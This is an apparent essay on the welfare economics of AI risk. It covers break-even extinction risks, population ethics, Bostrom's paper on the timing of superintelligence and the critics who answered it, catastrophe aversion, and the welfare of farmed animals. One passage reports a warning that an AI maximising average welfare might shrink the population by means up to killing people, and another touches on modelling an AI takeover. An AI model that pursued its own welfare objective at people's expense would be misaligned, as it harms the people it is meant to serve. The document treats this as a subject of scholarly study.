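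Their main example is a ten-year US programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, with a 7% discount rate and all the benefits arriving after ten years, these lives are worth $646 billion today. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the programme is worthwhile even if future people are given no weight.

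At the $0.75 million per life implied by asteroid spending, the benefits would be about $69 billion and the programme would fail the test. But Shulman and Thornley consider a 0.5-point reduction in risk more likely. With that figure and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be about $510 billion even at $0.75 million per life. The conclusion therefore depends at least as much on the programme's effectiveness, which they estimate by judgment, as on the value of life.

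Shulman and Thornley also accept the main lesson of the assurance problem, that citizens may be willing to pay for a moral cause only if others pay too. They would therefore let governments count what people would contribute to such causes collectively. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for humanity's distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few people might survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Sagoff would object that this still treats a moral judgment as a purchase. But the approach at least gives some weight to citizens' concern for future people, and campaigners can increase that weight by persuading citizens to care more.

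This defence works best for spending on safety. Building dangerous AI exposes people to a new risk, and the amount they would need to accept a risk can differ greatly from the amount they would pay to remove it. In the example with γ = 2, a person would give up at most 37.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of death, but would need three times their current consumption to accept one. Which figure a government should use depends on whether people have a right not to face the risk. Market behaviour can't be used to settle that, because people can only trade rights that the law has already assigned.

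## Which future people count, and how much?

People who don't exist yet can't buy, sell or vote, so an economist who writes a social welfare function has to choose how much weight to give them. Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Its main theories can give very different break-even risks for the same technology.

### Four theories and one example

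Suppose ten people are alive. Without AI, each of them will get 6 more units of welfare, and 40 people born later will get 6 each. If AI succeeds, the ten live much longer and get 18 each, and 70 people born later get 4 each in a more crowded world. If AI fails, the ten die immediately and nobody else is born.

| View | Value without AI | Value if AI succeeds | Largest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
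| Total: add up everyone's welfare | 300 | 460 | 35% |
| Average: divide the total by the number of people | 6 | 5.75 | None |
| Critical-level: a new life adds value only above a set level, here 4 | 140 | 180 | 22% |
| Person-affecting: count only people who will exist whatever we choose | 60 | 180 | 67% |

Three of the views fit into one equation. Let w be a person's welfare from now on, c the critical level, and a the weight on people born later:

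V = (sum of w over people alive now) + a × (sum of w − c over people born later)

The total view sets a = 1 and c = 0, and the critical-level view keeps a = 1 but raises c. The person-affecting view sets a = 0 because extinction would prevent every later birth, so whether any later person exists depends on what society chooses. Jones's term for future generations is the same kind of weight as a. The average view needs a different equation because it divides by the number of people.

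Each view has implications that many people reject. If the 70 later people were replaced by 7,000 with a welfare of only 0.1 each, the total view would raise the acceptable risk from 35% to 66%. This is an example of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population living well. A critical level avoids this, but then the birth of someone with a welfare of 3 counts as a loss, even though that person would be glad to be alive. On the average view, adding a person with a welfare of 5 to a world with an average of 6 makes things worse, although nobody is harmed. On the person-affecting view, the acceptable risk would stay at 67% even if success meant that the ten were the last people ever born.

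### How the total view gets into the equation

Growiec and Prettner describe a family of social welfare functions in which one parameter, ν, sets how much the number of people counts and another, μ, sets aversion to inequality. With a small correction, welfare at a given moment is

N^ν · u(ĉ), where ĉ = [(c₁^μ + … + c_N^μ)/N]^(1/μ)

Here N is the number of people and c₁ to c_N are their levels of consumption. The planner multiplies this expression by the discount factor and the chance that humanity is still alive, then adds up the results over time. The correction is the division by N inside the brackets. Without it, ĉ at μ = 1 would be humanity's total consumption, but both the average and total views require consumption per person.

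At ν = 0, the planner cares only about how well people live at each moment, which is a version of the average view. At ν = 1, doubling the population at the same standard of living makes a year twice as good. At ν = 0.5, it makes the year 1.4 times as good.

A modeller who multiplies flow utility by population, as Jones does with N·u(c), has therefore adopted the total view within each period, even if later periods are discounted. Growiec and Prettner note that this is the usual assumption in growth economics, and it often looks harmless because N cancels out when AI leaves the population unchanged. It matters a great deal when AI makes people live longer. In Jones's model with γ = 2, a singularity that also halves the death rate justifies a 30% risk of extinction. If birth and death rates both start at 1% a year, the justified risk falls to 19% when ν is lowered to 0.5, and to 7% when ν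 is lowered to 0, the same as for a singularity with no effect on mortality.

When population grows at a steady rate n, the effective discount rate is ρ − νn, where ν is 0 on the average view and 1 on the total view. With ρ = 3% and n = 2%, moving from the average view to the total view lowers that rate from 3% to 1%. In Growiec and Prettner's results for 30% growth, this raises the tolerable risk from 45% to 69% with log utility, but lowers it from 0.28% to 0.22% when utility has a curvature of 1.5.

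The other parameter, μ, determines how ĉ, the typical standard of living, is calculated when incomes differ. If one person consumes $20,000 a year and another $80,000, ĉ is $50,000 at μ = 1, $32,000 at μ = −1, and close to $20,000 when μ is a very large negative number. Growiec and Prettner call this last case Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, because only the worst-off person counts. They call the case with μ = 1 and ν = 1 Benthamite, after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. But a utilitarian who adds up each person's utility would need μ = 1 − γ, which is −1 at γ = 2. These two values of μ give the same ĉ only if everyone consumes the same amount.

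Growiec and Prettner present these functions as goals that a powerful AI might pursue. An AI that maximised average welfare at each moment would have a reason to keep the population small, and they warn that its methods could range from birth control to killing. More generally, they argue that an AI aligned with human welfare in principle could still harm many people if its parameters differed from those people's own.

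### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives no weight to later generations and sets aside digital minds. The 97% limit on acceptable risk comes from comparing a life expectancy of 1,400 years with AI to one of 40 years without it. The 1,400 years is 1/0.0007, which assumes aFixed yearly death rate of about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. If AI raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%. Doubling the quality of those 60 years would raise it to 67%.

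Society could also wait until AI is safer. Suppose the risk at launch starts at p and falls by a fixed fraction each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate of decline r. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. The delay that gives people now alive the most expected years is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is 19%. Waiting another year would lower it by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die in that year, and four in five of them would have survived an earlier launch, so the gain and loss are about equal.

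Bostrom then adds three assumptions, each on top of the previous ones. The delays below come from the paper, and the largest acceptable risks follow from its formulas.

| Assumptions | Largest risk worth taking, now or never | Delay if risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year | Delay if risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year | Delay if risk is 80% and falls by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
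| Add a 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 76 years |
| Make life after AI twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 27 years |
| Add curvature over life-years | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 32 years |

The 97% figure is sensitive to the discount rate. At a 3% rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only 33 years of present-day life, compared with 18 for an ordinary remaining lifespan, and the acceptable risk falls by more than half. The recommended delay is fairly stable when safety improves quickly, but it varies by decades when the risk is high and safety improves slowly. If life after AI would be much better than life now, discounting can also favor a shorter delay, because an impatient person wants the better life to start sooner.

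The curvature in the last row applies to years of life, not to consumption as γ does. At Bostrom's value of 0.26, 1,400 undiscounted years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times. That value comes from health economics, where researchers ask about ordinary lifespans, so applying it to 1,400 years is a very long extrapolation.

Bostrom also considers the possibility that safety research will speed up once researchers can test a finished system. He therefore suggests developing the capability quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could move development to less careful countries or become permanent.

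### Priority to the worse off

So far everyone's years of life have counted equally. Prioritarians believe that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and many of them won't live long enough to benefit from a later one.

The conflict between people's interests depends on how long each expects to live. Suppose an 80-year-old has 8 years left, a 20-year-old has 60 years left, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's formula without discounting, the best choice is an immediate launch for the older person and a delay of 12.7 years for the younger one. A planner who adds up both people's expected years would wait 2.9 years. Doubling the older person's weight shortens the wait to 1.1 years, and doubling the younger person's weight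 lengthens it to 6 years.

The effect of priority to the worse off therefore depends on which of them is worse off. Bostrom considers four ways of judging this by length of life:

| What makes someone badly off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Having few years left | Older people | Earlier |
| Having lived few years so far | Younger people | Later |
| Having a short life in total | In rich countries, mostly older people | Earlier |
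| Dying before about 70 | Younger people | Much later |

The third row reflects medical progress, which should give today's children longer lives than their grandparents had. In poor countries the effect is unclear because many infants die. The last row, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" stance, delays the launch for the further reason that AI has less to offer if years beyond 70 add little value.

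Bostrom rejects the two standards that favour the young. In one example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. Bostrom finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived less. The other standard, the full cup, treats 70 years as enough, but people may think this because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which successful AI might cure. Even today, more than two-thirds of the patients in a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

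These arguments are reasonable, but they are moral arguments about when a life has been long enough. Bostrom notes that bioethicists have defended a related "fair innings" view, on which people who have not yet had a normal lifespan deserve priority. A planner who agreed with that view could put more weight on the young and wait longer. The abstract nevertheless states that priority to the worse off shortens timelines, without mentioning that this depends on when a life counts as long enough.

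### The dispute over the premise

Critics on LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, objected mainly that it counts only existing people. One compared this to the outlook of someone who doesn't mind killing others to stay alive, and argued that the premise determines the answer, because if only people now alive matter and only AI can save them from ageing, they should obviously gamble on it. Other commenters replied that person-affecting views are a serious position in ethics, and that people can hold them out of concern for those already suffering.

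The critics also objected to Bostrom's framing. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and in the conclusion he calls this the appropriate analogy without repeating that it assumes a person-affecting view. Bostrom answered that the premise could hardly be more prominent, since the title ends with "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". One critic replied that existing people care about the future too, so "considerations for existing people" need not exclude it.

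The paper does disclose its premise in the title, abstract and introduction. The objection to the surgery analogy is stronger. A patient with a fatal illness will die without the operation, and everyone now alive will die unless there is some way to stop ageing. But humanity has always outlived its members, so comparing it to a dying patient is accurate only if the reader already accepts that later generations don't count.

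Bostrom also argued that governments decide on an even narrower basis, giving little weight to people not yet conceived and not much to foreigners. The critic pointed to climate policy and rules for storing nuclear waste over centuries, and predicted that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe even if everyone alive could still lead a happy life. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on benefits for current citizens and leave debts to later ones. Both could be right, because governments may care about future people but much less than they care about current ones.

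Even a little concern for later generations changes the result considerably. One commenter suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone who might come after them. In Bostrom's undiscounted example with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, this assumption would lengthen the delay from 9.4 years to almost 20 and lower the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

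A planner could include concern for future generations without leaving the person-affecting view, by counting what living people want as well as how long and how well they live. Bostrom suggests that people's concern for their relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake while younger people would hurry for their parents'. This covers only relatives who are already alive. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the calculation leaves out people's concern for future generations. He expects that most people, if asked, would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey to support this, nor does Bostrom cite one showing that people would accept the risks in the tables.

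Häggström calls the passage that postpones the impersonal analysis a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the conclusions as only what follows from one perspective. Philosophers ordinarily work out what follows from a premise, and Bostrom had defended the paper on those grounds. Häggström replies that researchers are responsible for which premises they choose to study first, especially if policymakers may act on the results.

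Häggström's remaining objection is about consent. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree may be too much, since it would amount to a ban, but holds that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. This requirement would apply whichever people the planner counted, so a risk could pass Bostrom's test, or a test based on the total view, and still be one that nobody had the right to impose.

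### Waiting for the sake of later generations

In earlier work, Bostrom took what the 2026 paper calls the impersonal perspective, which counts everyone who might ever live. Bostrom summarises a 2003 paper as showing that even very long delays in technological development can be the best choice if they lower existential risk. In a 2013 paper, which Häggström quotes, Bostrom put the expected value of reducing that risk by a millionth of a percentage point at more than a hundred times the value of a million lives.

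A simple calculation shows why the advice changes. Suppose humanity could last another billion years at its present size, and a planner who holds the total view doesn't discount the future. Delaying AI for ten years loses at most ten of those years, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. The same delay is very bad for people now alive, because about 22% of them would die during it.

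The difference is easiest to see in Bostrom's timing problem. The table compares the best delays when the risk from AI starts at 50%. It assumes that the future is vast if humanity survives, that other dangers pose a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, and that successful AI would remove those dangers.

| People counted | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today | 9.4 years | None |
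| Everyone who might ever live | 38 years | 170 years |

Under the total view, the planner would wait much longer here but wouldn't give up AI. At a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, humanity would last 1,000 years on average. If successful AI would extend this to a million years and the choice were now or never, the planner would accept a risk of up to 99.9%, which is higher than Bostrom's 97%. In this example, people who count future generations disagree with those who ignore them mainly about how long to wait.

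### After a catastrophe that some people survive

The total view makes extinction far worse than other disasters only under certain assumptions about how populations grow. Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than the difference between the first and second, because only extinction prevents all later generations from living.

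Alexandrie and Eden (2023) point out in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that this assumes the survivors' descendants would eventually restore the population. Suppose humanity would otherwise last 1,000 generations of equal size. If the population stays at 1% of its former level for ten generations and then recovers, about 1% of all future lives are lost, compared with 100% in extinction. If the population never recovers, 99% are lost, which is almost as bad as extinction.

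Whether it recovers depends on how many children people choose to have. Alexandrie and Eden compare three models:

- In a Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster each survivor has more land and income, so families have more children until the population returns to its old size.
- If social norms determine family size, a disaster that kills half of all people leaves the population half as large for as long as the norms last.
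- In the Barro–Becker model, which economists commonly use to study fertility, scarce workers earn higher wages. This makes children more affordable, but it also makes time spent raising them more costly. With Alexandrie and Eden's parameters, the population partly recovers if fewer than 13% of people die, while larger disasters short of extinction reduce it by even more in the long run than at first.

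In standard economic models of fertility, a disaster that destroyed people and capital in equal proportion would also do permanent damage. If a nuclear war killed half of humanity and destroyed half of its factories and homes, the survivors would have the same wages and wealth per person as before, so they would have no economic reason to have larger families.

Alexandrie and Eden use these results to compare ways of spending money. They assume that governments already balance their spending to protect people now alive, so the long-term benefit of preventing a disaster depends on the share of future lives that would be lost, divided by the share of current lives that would be lost. This ratio is 1 for extinction. For smaller disasters, it is below 1 if the population recovers, 1 if the loss is permanent, and above 1 if the loss grows. In the last two cases, preventing a smaller disaster can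 be as good a use of money as preventing extinction, or better.

In their most extreme illustration, Alexandrie and Eden consider saving a life with malaria nets for $5,000 and adding $40,000 of capital so that the extra person doesn't lower wealth per head. If the Barro–Becker model held forever, this would save about 1,000 times as many future lives per dollar as preventing pandemics would, according to one published estimate. They rightly warn against taking the figure literally, since it projects today's family decisions over humanity's entire future.

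The evidence against a Malthusian recovery is better. Birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer, and in many countries they are now too low to keep the population stable. Alexandrie and Eden accept that resource limits might return, perhaps because high-fertility groups become most of the population or because AI expands production until land or energy runs short.

Their argument starts from the total view, but they note that the average view has similar implications in practice if it covers everyone who has ever lived. Suppose 100 billion people have already lived, with an average welfare of 3. Adding one future person at 6 raises the average slightly, and adding a second raises it by almost the same amount. Extra lives then count much as they would on a critical-level view with the level set at 3. Growiec and Prettner's version instead takes a new average at each moment. On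 that version, the death of 99% of people would not count as a loss if the survivors lived as well as before.

Most economic models of AI catastrophe avoid these questions by allowing only survival or extinction. An AI takeover that left a few million people alive would be harder to value. On the total view, the modeller would have to forecast how many descendants the survivors would have, but that forecast would make no difference on Bostrom's person-affecting view.

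## Is a 10% chance that everyone dies worse than the certain death of 10%?

Jones mentions at the end of *The AI Dilemma* that the planner treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people feel that the two should count differently, and Jones says allowing for this "could lead to more conservative cutoffs". This equivalence is why a cut in ordinary deaths can justify such a large risk of extinction in Jones's tables.

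Bostrom also treats the two as equivalent, and adds in a footnote that the probability of doom could be read as the expected fraction of humanity that dies when superintelligence arrives. A critic applied this equivalence to the 97% limit on acceptable risk. Killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would give an average of 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 people can expect now, so it would pass the same test. The critic called this horrible, and argued that anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should consider a 97% chance of extinction even worse, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

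Bostrom replied that the 97% model shows what would raise life expectancy, not what is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some egalitarians would object to the very unequal results. The critic thought the problem also affected the more elaborate models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its value each year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's timing formula is after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. Under the interpretation in the footnote, launching then is equivalent to killing about a third of humanity.

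### Ten people and one expected death

Suppose ten people face one of three dangers. In the first, only Ann will die. In the second, one of the ten, chosen by lot, will die. In the third, there is a 10% chance that all ten die. The expected number of deaths is one in each case, and in the second and third each person's risk is 10%. The table gives survivors a welfare of 1 and the dead a welfare of 0.

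| What the planner cares about | Ann dies | One dies, chosen by lot | 10% chance that all die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total welfare | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Equal chances (sum of the square roots of each person's expected welfare) | 9 | 9.49 | 9.49 |
| Equal results (the equally distributed equivalent, explained below) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Avoiding catastrophe (expected square of the number of deaths; lower is better) | 1 | 1 | 10 |

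Ex ante equity is fairness in how people share a risk before anyone knows the outcome, while ex post equity is fairness in how their lives compare afterwards. The result is very unequal if one person dies and nine live, but perfectly equal if all ten die. Ex post equity therefore favours a 10% chance that all ten die over the certain death of one. Catastrophe aversion, the view that one event that kills many is worse than separate deaths with the same expected number, favours the certain death.

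### Fair chances

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a strong theoretical defence of the planner who adds up welfare. He proved that if a planner always maximises the expected value of some measure of social welfare, and always prefers an option that gives everyone higher expected welfare, then the measure must be a weighted sum of individual welfare. With equal weights, the three dangers in the table are equally bad by this measure.

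Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this ignores fairness. A planner can give a prize to Ann or toss a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets it. Total welfare is the same either way, but the coin toss gives Bob a chance, which Diamond thought made it better. A model can allow for this by applying inequality aversion to people's expected welfare, as in the table's row for equal chances.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey explains what is wrong with that solution in *Assessing risky social situations* (2009). Suppose that two regions each have a welfare of 5, and that climate change will leave one with 9 and the other with 1, but nobody knows which. Each region's expected welfare is still 5, so a planner who looks only at expected welfare calls climate change harmless. But the planner knows that, whichever region loses, the result will be worse than no climate change. The philosopher John Broome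 has suggested counting fairness as part of welfare, so that Bob is a little better off for having had a chance, even if he loses.

Fair chances can also conflict with avoiding catastrophe, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980. Suppose one person faces a 20% risk of death and another faces none, so there is no chance that both die. If a planner equalises the risks at 10% each, and they are independent, the expected number of deaths is still 0.2, but there is a 1% chance that both die. The chance that nobody dies also rises, from 80% to 81%. A planner who wants equal risks therefore has to accept a wider spread of outcomes.

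Rheinberger and Treich (2016) point out in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* that Keeney's theorem assumes independent risks. This makes it less relevant to an AI takeover, in which people would live or die together. In the example with ten people, a planner can give everyone the same risk and rule out the death of all ten by choosing one victim by lot.

### Fair results

Fleurbaey proposes judging each possible final outcome first and averaging over the outcomes afterwards. For each outcome, the planner finds the equally distributed equivalent, e, the level of welfare that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it:

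e = φ⁻¹[(φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ))/n]

Here u₁ to uₙ are the welfare levels of the n people, and φ is a function that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root. If nine of the ten people live, the average of the square roots is 0.9, and squaring it gives e = 0.81. If all ten live, e is 1, and if all die, e is 0. A 10% chance that everyone dies is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90, which is better than the 0.81 from one certain death. This planner would accept up to a 19% chance that all ten die to avoid the certain death of one.

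Converting the average back with φ⁻¹ is essential, because a planner who only added up the square roots would be indifferent between all three dangers and more cautious than the people affected. In the earlier example, where AI raises everyone's flow utility from 6 to 7.5, square roots of this kind lowered the break-even risk from 20% to 11%. But each person in that example would accept a 20% risk, and nobody could end up worse off than anyone else. Fleurbaey argues that a planner should follow people's own view of a risk when no inequality can result. With the equally distributed equivalent, the break-even risk is 20% again.

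The method also distinguishes the two bargains in the dispute over Bostrom's footnote. The planner would still accept a 97% chance of extinction, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years, more than the present 40. The planner would reject the certain death of 97% of humanity, which is worth only 1.3 years (0.03² × 1,400). But with square roots the planner would still agree to kill up to 83% of humanity, so ruling out mass killing would take a much stronger aversion to inequality. If φ is a logarithm, however, one certain death reduces e to zero, and the planner would prefer a 99% chance that everyone dies to that one death, which few people who care about equality would accept.

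Another drawback is that people who aren't in danger can change the decision. Suppose only two people exist, and the planner must choose between the certain death of one and a 60% chance that both die. With square roots, the certain death is worth 0.25 and the gamble 0.40, so the planner gambles. Now add eight people who are safe whatever happens. The certain death is worth 0.81 and the gamble 0.78, so the planner chooses the certain death.

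The eight could also be people who died long ago, and the planner would then need to know how well past generations lived before deciding about AI. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) examines which versions of Fleurbaey's method avoid this problem. To avoid it, the planner must either add up welfare, as Harsanyi did, or use a particular multiplicative formula that works only if people's welfare stays within certain limits.

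### How catastrophe aversion changes discounting

Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, also use a multiplicative formula, but theirs allows for catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich write the value of an outcome as

W = (1/ε)·[1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂)…(1 − εuₙ)]

A positive ε means that the planner is averse to catastrophe. If ε is 0.1 and each survivor has a welfare of 1, each additional survivor adds 10% less value than the one before, so losing the last few people is the worst loss. In the example with ten people, the certain death of one is worth 6.13, and a 10% chance that all die is worth 5.86. The planner would accept at most a 5.9% chance of losing everyone to avoid one certain death, compared with 19% for Fleurbaey's planner.

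The same formula produces a discount rate when the people live one after another. Treat each year's population as one person with welfare u, and suppose that humanity faces an extinction risk M every year. The weight on each year's welfare is then the previous year's weight multiplied by

(1 − M)(1 − εu)

The first factor is the usual discount for the chance that nobody will be alive then. The second comes from catastrophe aversion. A catastrophe-averse planner worries most about histories that end early, and anyone alive in 2200 belongs to a history that has already lasted a fairly long time, so helping them does nothing for the worst cases. With M and εu both at 1%, a year of welfare a century from now counts for 13% of a year today, rather than the 37% implied by the first factor alone.

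This planner has no preference for earlier generations as such. If everyone knew how long humanity would last, the order of the factors in the formula would not matter, and every generation would count equally. The planner can therefore treat generations impartially and still discount the future by more than the risk of extinction. An economist who observed only the discount rate might mistake it for pure time preference.

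Catastrophe aversion of this kind also lowers the break-even risk, from 20% to 10% if M stays at 1% and AI makes every later year 25% better. It also limits how much risk a long future can justify, because W can never exceed 1/ε. Here 1/ε equals 100 years of present-day welfare, and the future without AI is already worth about 50, so the planner would refuse any risk above about 50%, even for an endless future. Without catastrophe aversion, the planner would accept any risk short of certainty for such a future.

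### What people choose in surveys

Catastrophe aversion may be less common than Jones's remark about people's instincts suggests. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies that asked people to choose between safety policies affecting others, and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Of the 19 results they list, 13 point to catastrophe acceptance, a preference for the option with the wider range of possible death tolls. Three point to aversion and three are mixed.

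In the study closest to the example with ten people, Hammerton and colleagues asked in 1982 whether society should sacrifice one anonymous person to save 99 others, or let all 100 each face an independent 1% risk of death. Of 118 people, 100 chose the sacrifice. But when Keller and Sarin later repeated the question, 42 of 53 chose to let everyone face the risk. Because the risks were independent, there was virtually no chance that all 100 would die, so we can't infer much about extinction from either result.

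Other studies mix attitudes to catastrophe with attitudes to fairness. Keller and Sarin asked people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could leave everyone with a 10% risk of death, or half with a 5% risk and half with 15%. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal risks. This counts as catastrophe acceptance, for the reason Keeney gave. But equal risks raise the variance of the number of deaths only from 8.75 to 9, so the participants were surely thinking about fairness.

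People's choices also depend on how the options are worded. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people, and one programme has a fixed result while the other is a gamble. When the fixed result was described as 400 people dying, 78% preferred the gamble. When it was described as 200 people being saved, 72% preferred the fixed result. James Druckman later tested a version that mentioned both the deaths and the survivors, and 43% chose the fixed result.

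The type of danger also seems to matter. In a survey about the London Underground, 67% of people thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20% thought the opposite. But a study of power generation found aversion to catastrophic nuclear accidents. Rheinberger and Treich connect this aversion with dread and a lack of personal control, which would apply more to an AI takeover than to road or rail accidents.

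All these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. They are decent evidence that people don't generally want regulators to give extra weight to large accidents, but weak evidence about the death of everyone, which differs from a large accident in more than size.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked about extinction directly, in samples totalling 2,507 people in the UK and the US. Participants thought that humanity should prevent extinction, but they did not generally consider it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that humanity barely survived and could recover from. More participants considered extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species. One explanation is that people think mainly of the victims when asked about human extinction, but of the species when asked about animals. In that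 case, the answers are weak evidence of how much weight people would give to later generations if they thought about them.

### Dying together and losing the future

People can have opposite attitudes to deaths that happen together. The US president and vice president avoid travelling on the same plane, so that one accident can't kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four planes, one of which is defective, and thought they should fly together. Each person's risk is the same however they split up, but flying together almost eliminates the chance that some of them will have to mourn the others.

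The consequences of simultaneous death explain both examples, without assuming that it is bad in itself. The president and vice president travel separately because the country could otherwise lose both of the people meant to lead it. Extinction would similarly leave nobody to continue what people value and, as in the family's case, nobody to grieve. Fleurbaey suspects that catastrophe avoidance seems attractive only because people worry about the generations that would never exist. On this view, a planner who already counts those generations has no reason to add a separate penalty for catastrophe.

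Readers who think a 10% chance that everyone dies is worse than the certain death of 10% can test whether the loss of future generations is their reason by supposing that everyone alive is already infertile. If the 10% chance still seems worse, the reason must be something else, but if the two now seem equally bad, the loss of future generations was probably the reason.

The two concerns affect the break-even risk differently. The table assumes that AI raises the total welfare of people now alive from 100 to 125, and each row after the first adds one concern. Where later people count, the table assumes that they will exist as long as anyone survives, which requires the kind of population recovery that Alexandrie and Eden question.

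| What the planner counts | Largest acceptable chance that everyone dies | Largest share of people who may die for certain |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare of people now alive | 20% | 20% |
| The death of everyone as twice as bad as separate deaths | 10% | 20% |
| Equal results, with Fleurbaey's method and square roots | 20% | 11% |
| Later people with a welfare of 900, whom AI does not benefit | 2.4% | 20% |
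| Later people whose welfare AI raises from 900 to 1,125 | 20% | Any share short of everyone |

If a penalty for dying together makes the death of everyone count as twice as bad as the same number of separate deaths, every break-even risk calculated with extinction valued at zero falls by half. Jones's 30% for a singularity with halved mortality becomes 15%, and the 4.9% for fast growth alone becomes about 2.5%. Concern for future people lowers the break-even risk sharply if AI mainly benefits people now alive, but leaves it at 20% if later generations gain in the same proportion.

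The bottom row also supports part of the critic's argument against Bostrom. Once later generations count, the certain death of 97% is much better than a 97% chance of extinction, and a planner who adds up welfare may even approve of the deaths. Most people would regard this as a reason to give individuals a right not to be killed for the benefit of others, but none of the rules in the table includes such a right.

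Economists can also include catastrophe aversion without giving it a separate parameter. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner valued each life lost to extinction at $28 million. Rheinberger and Treich say he inflated this figure to reflect the horror of the event, and they put the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure for an ordinary statistical life at about $8 million. Applied only to extinction, a premium of that size would lower a break-even risk of 20% to about 6%. But Posner's figure doesn't separate the horror of everyone dying together from the loss of the future, so an economist who then added a term for future generations might count that loss twice.

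## What changes if animals and digital minds count?

Economic growth also affects animals, especially those people raise for food, and it may eventually affect AI systems that can fare well or badly. Neither Jones's break-even risks nor Growiec and Prettner's account for these groups.

Leaving a group out of a social welfare function gives its welfare a weight of exactly zero. A function that counted other groups would be

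W = H + a·N·w

with one term a·N·w for each group. Here H is human welfare, N is the number of individuals in the group, and w is their average welfare, which can be negative. The weight a is the amount of human welfare that counts for as much as one unit of theirs.

A modeller can defend the zero as a factual claim that the group has no welfare (w = 0), or as a moral claim that its welfare doesn't matter (a = 0). Leaving the group out is also harmless if it would fare equally well whether society forgoes AI, adopts it successfully or dies out, because its term then cancels out of the break-even formula. Deep-sea fish might nearly meet this condition, but farmed chickens don't, because they exist only as long as people breed them.

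### A decision about growth with chickens in it

Suppose again that AI would raise human welfare from 100 to 125, which gives a break-even risk of 20%. The society has 100 people, who keep 300 chickens in bad conditions, each with a welfare of −0.5. If people ate twice as much chicken once they were richer, AI would add 25 units of human welfare but also 300 more chickens, which would subtract 150a, where a is the weight given to chicken welfare relative to human welfare. If a is above 1/6, faster growth would make the world worse even if it carried no risk.

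AI might instead make it cheap to produce meat without animals. Ending chicken farming would then add 150a, and concern for chickens would become a reason to accept more risk. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth taking in each case, assuming chicken farming ends if humanity does.

| Weight on chickens, a | AI doubles chicken farming | AI ends chicken farming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
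| 0.0035 | 19.7% | 20.4% |
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 32% |
| 0.332 | None | 60% |
| 0.869 | Extinction ranks above both futures | Any risk |

The numbers of people and chickens are invented, but 0.0035, 0.332 and 0.869 are published estimates of how much welfare a chicken can have compared with a human. At the highest estimate, the chickens' suffering outweighs all human welfare even without AI. Total welfare is then negative, so a planner who values extinction at zero would prefer extinction to the present world.

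### How economists weigh a chicken against a person

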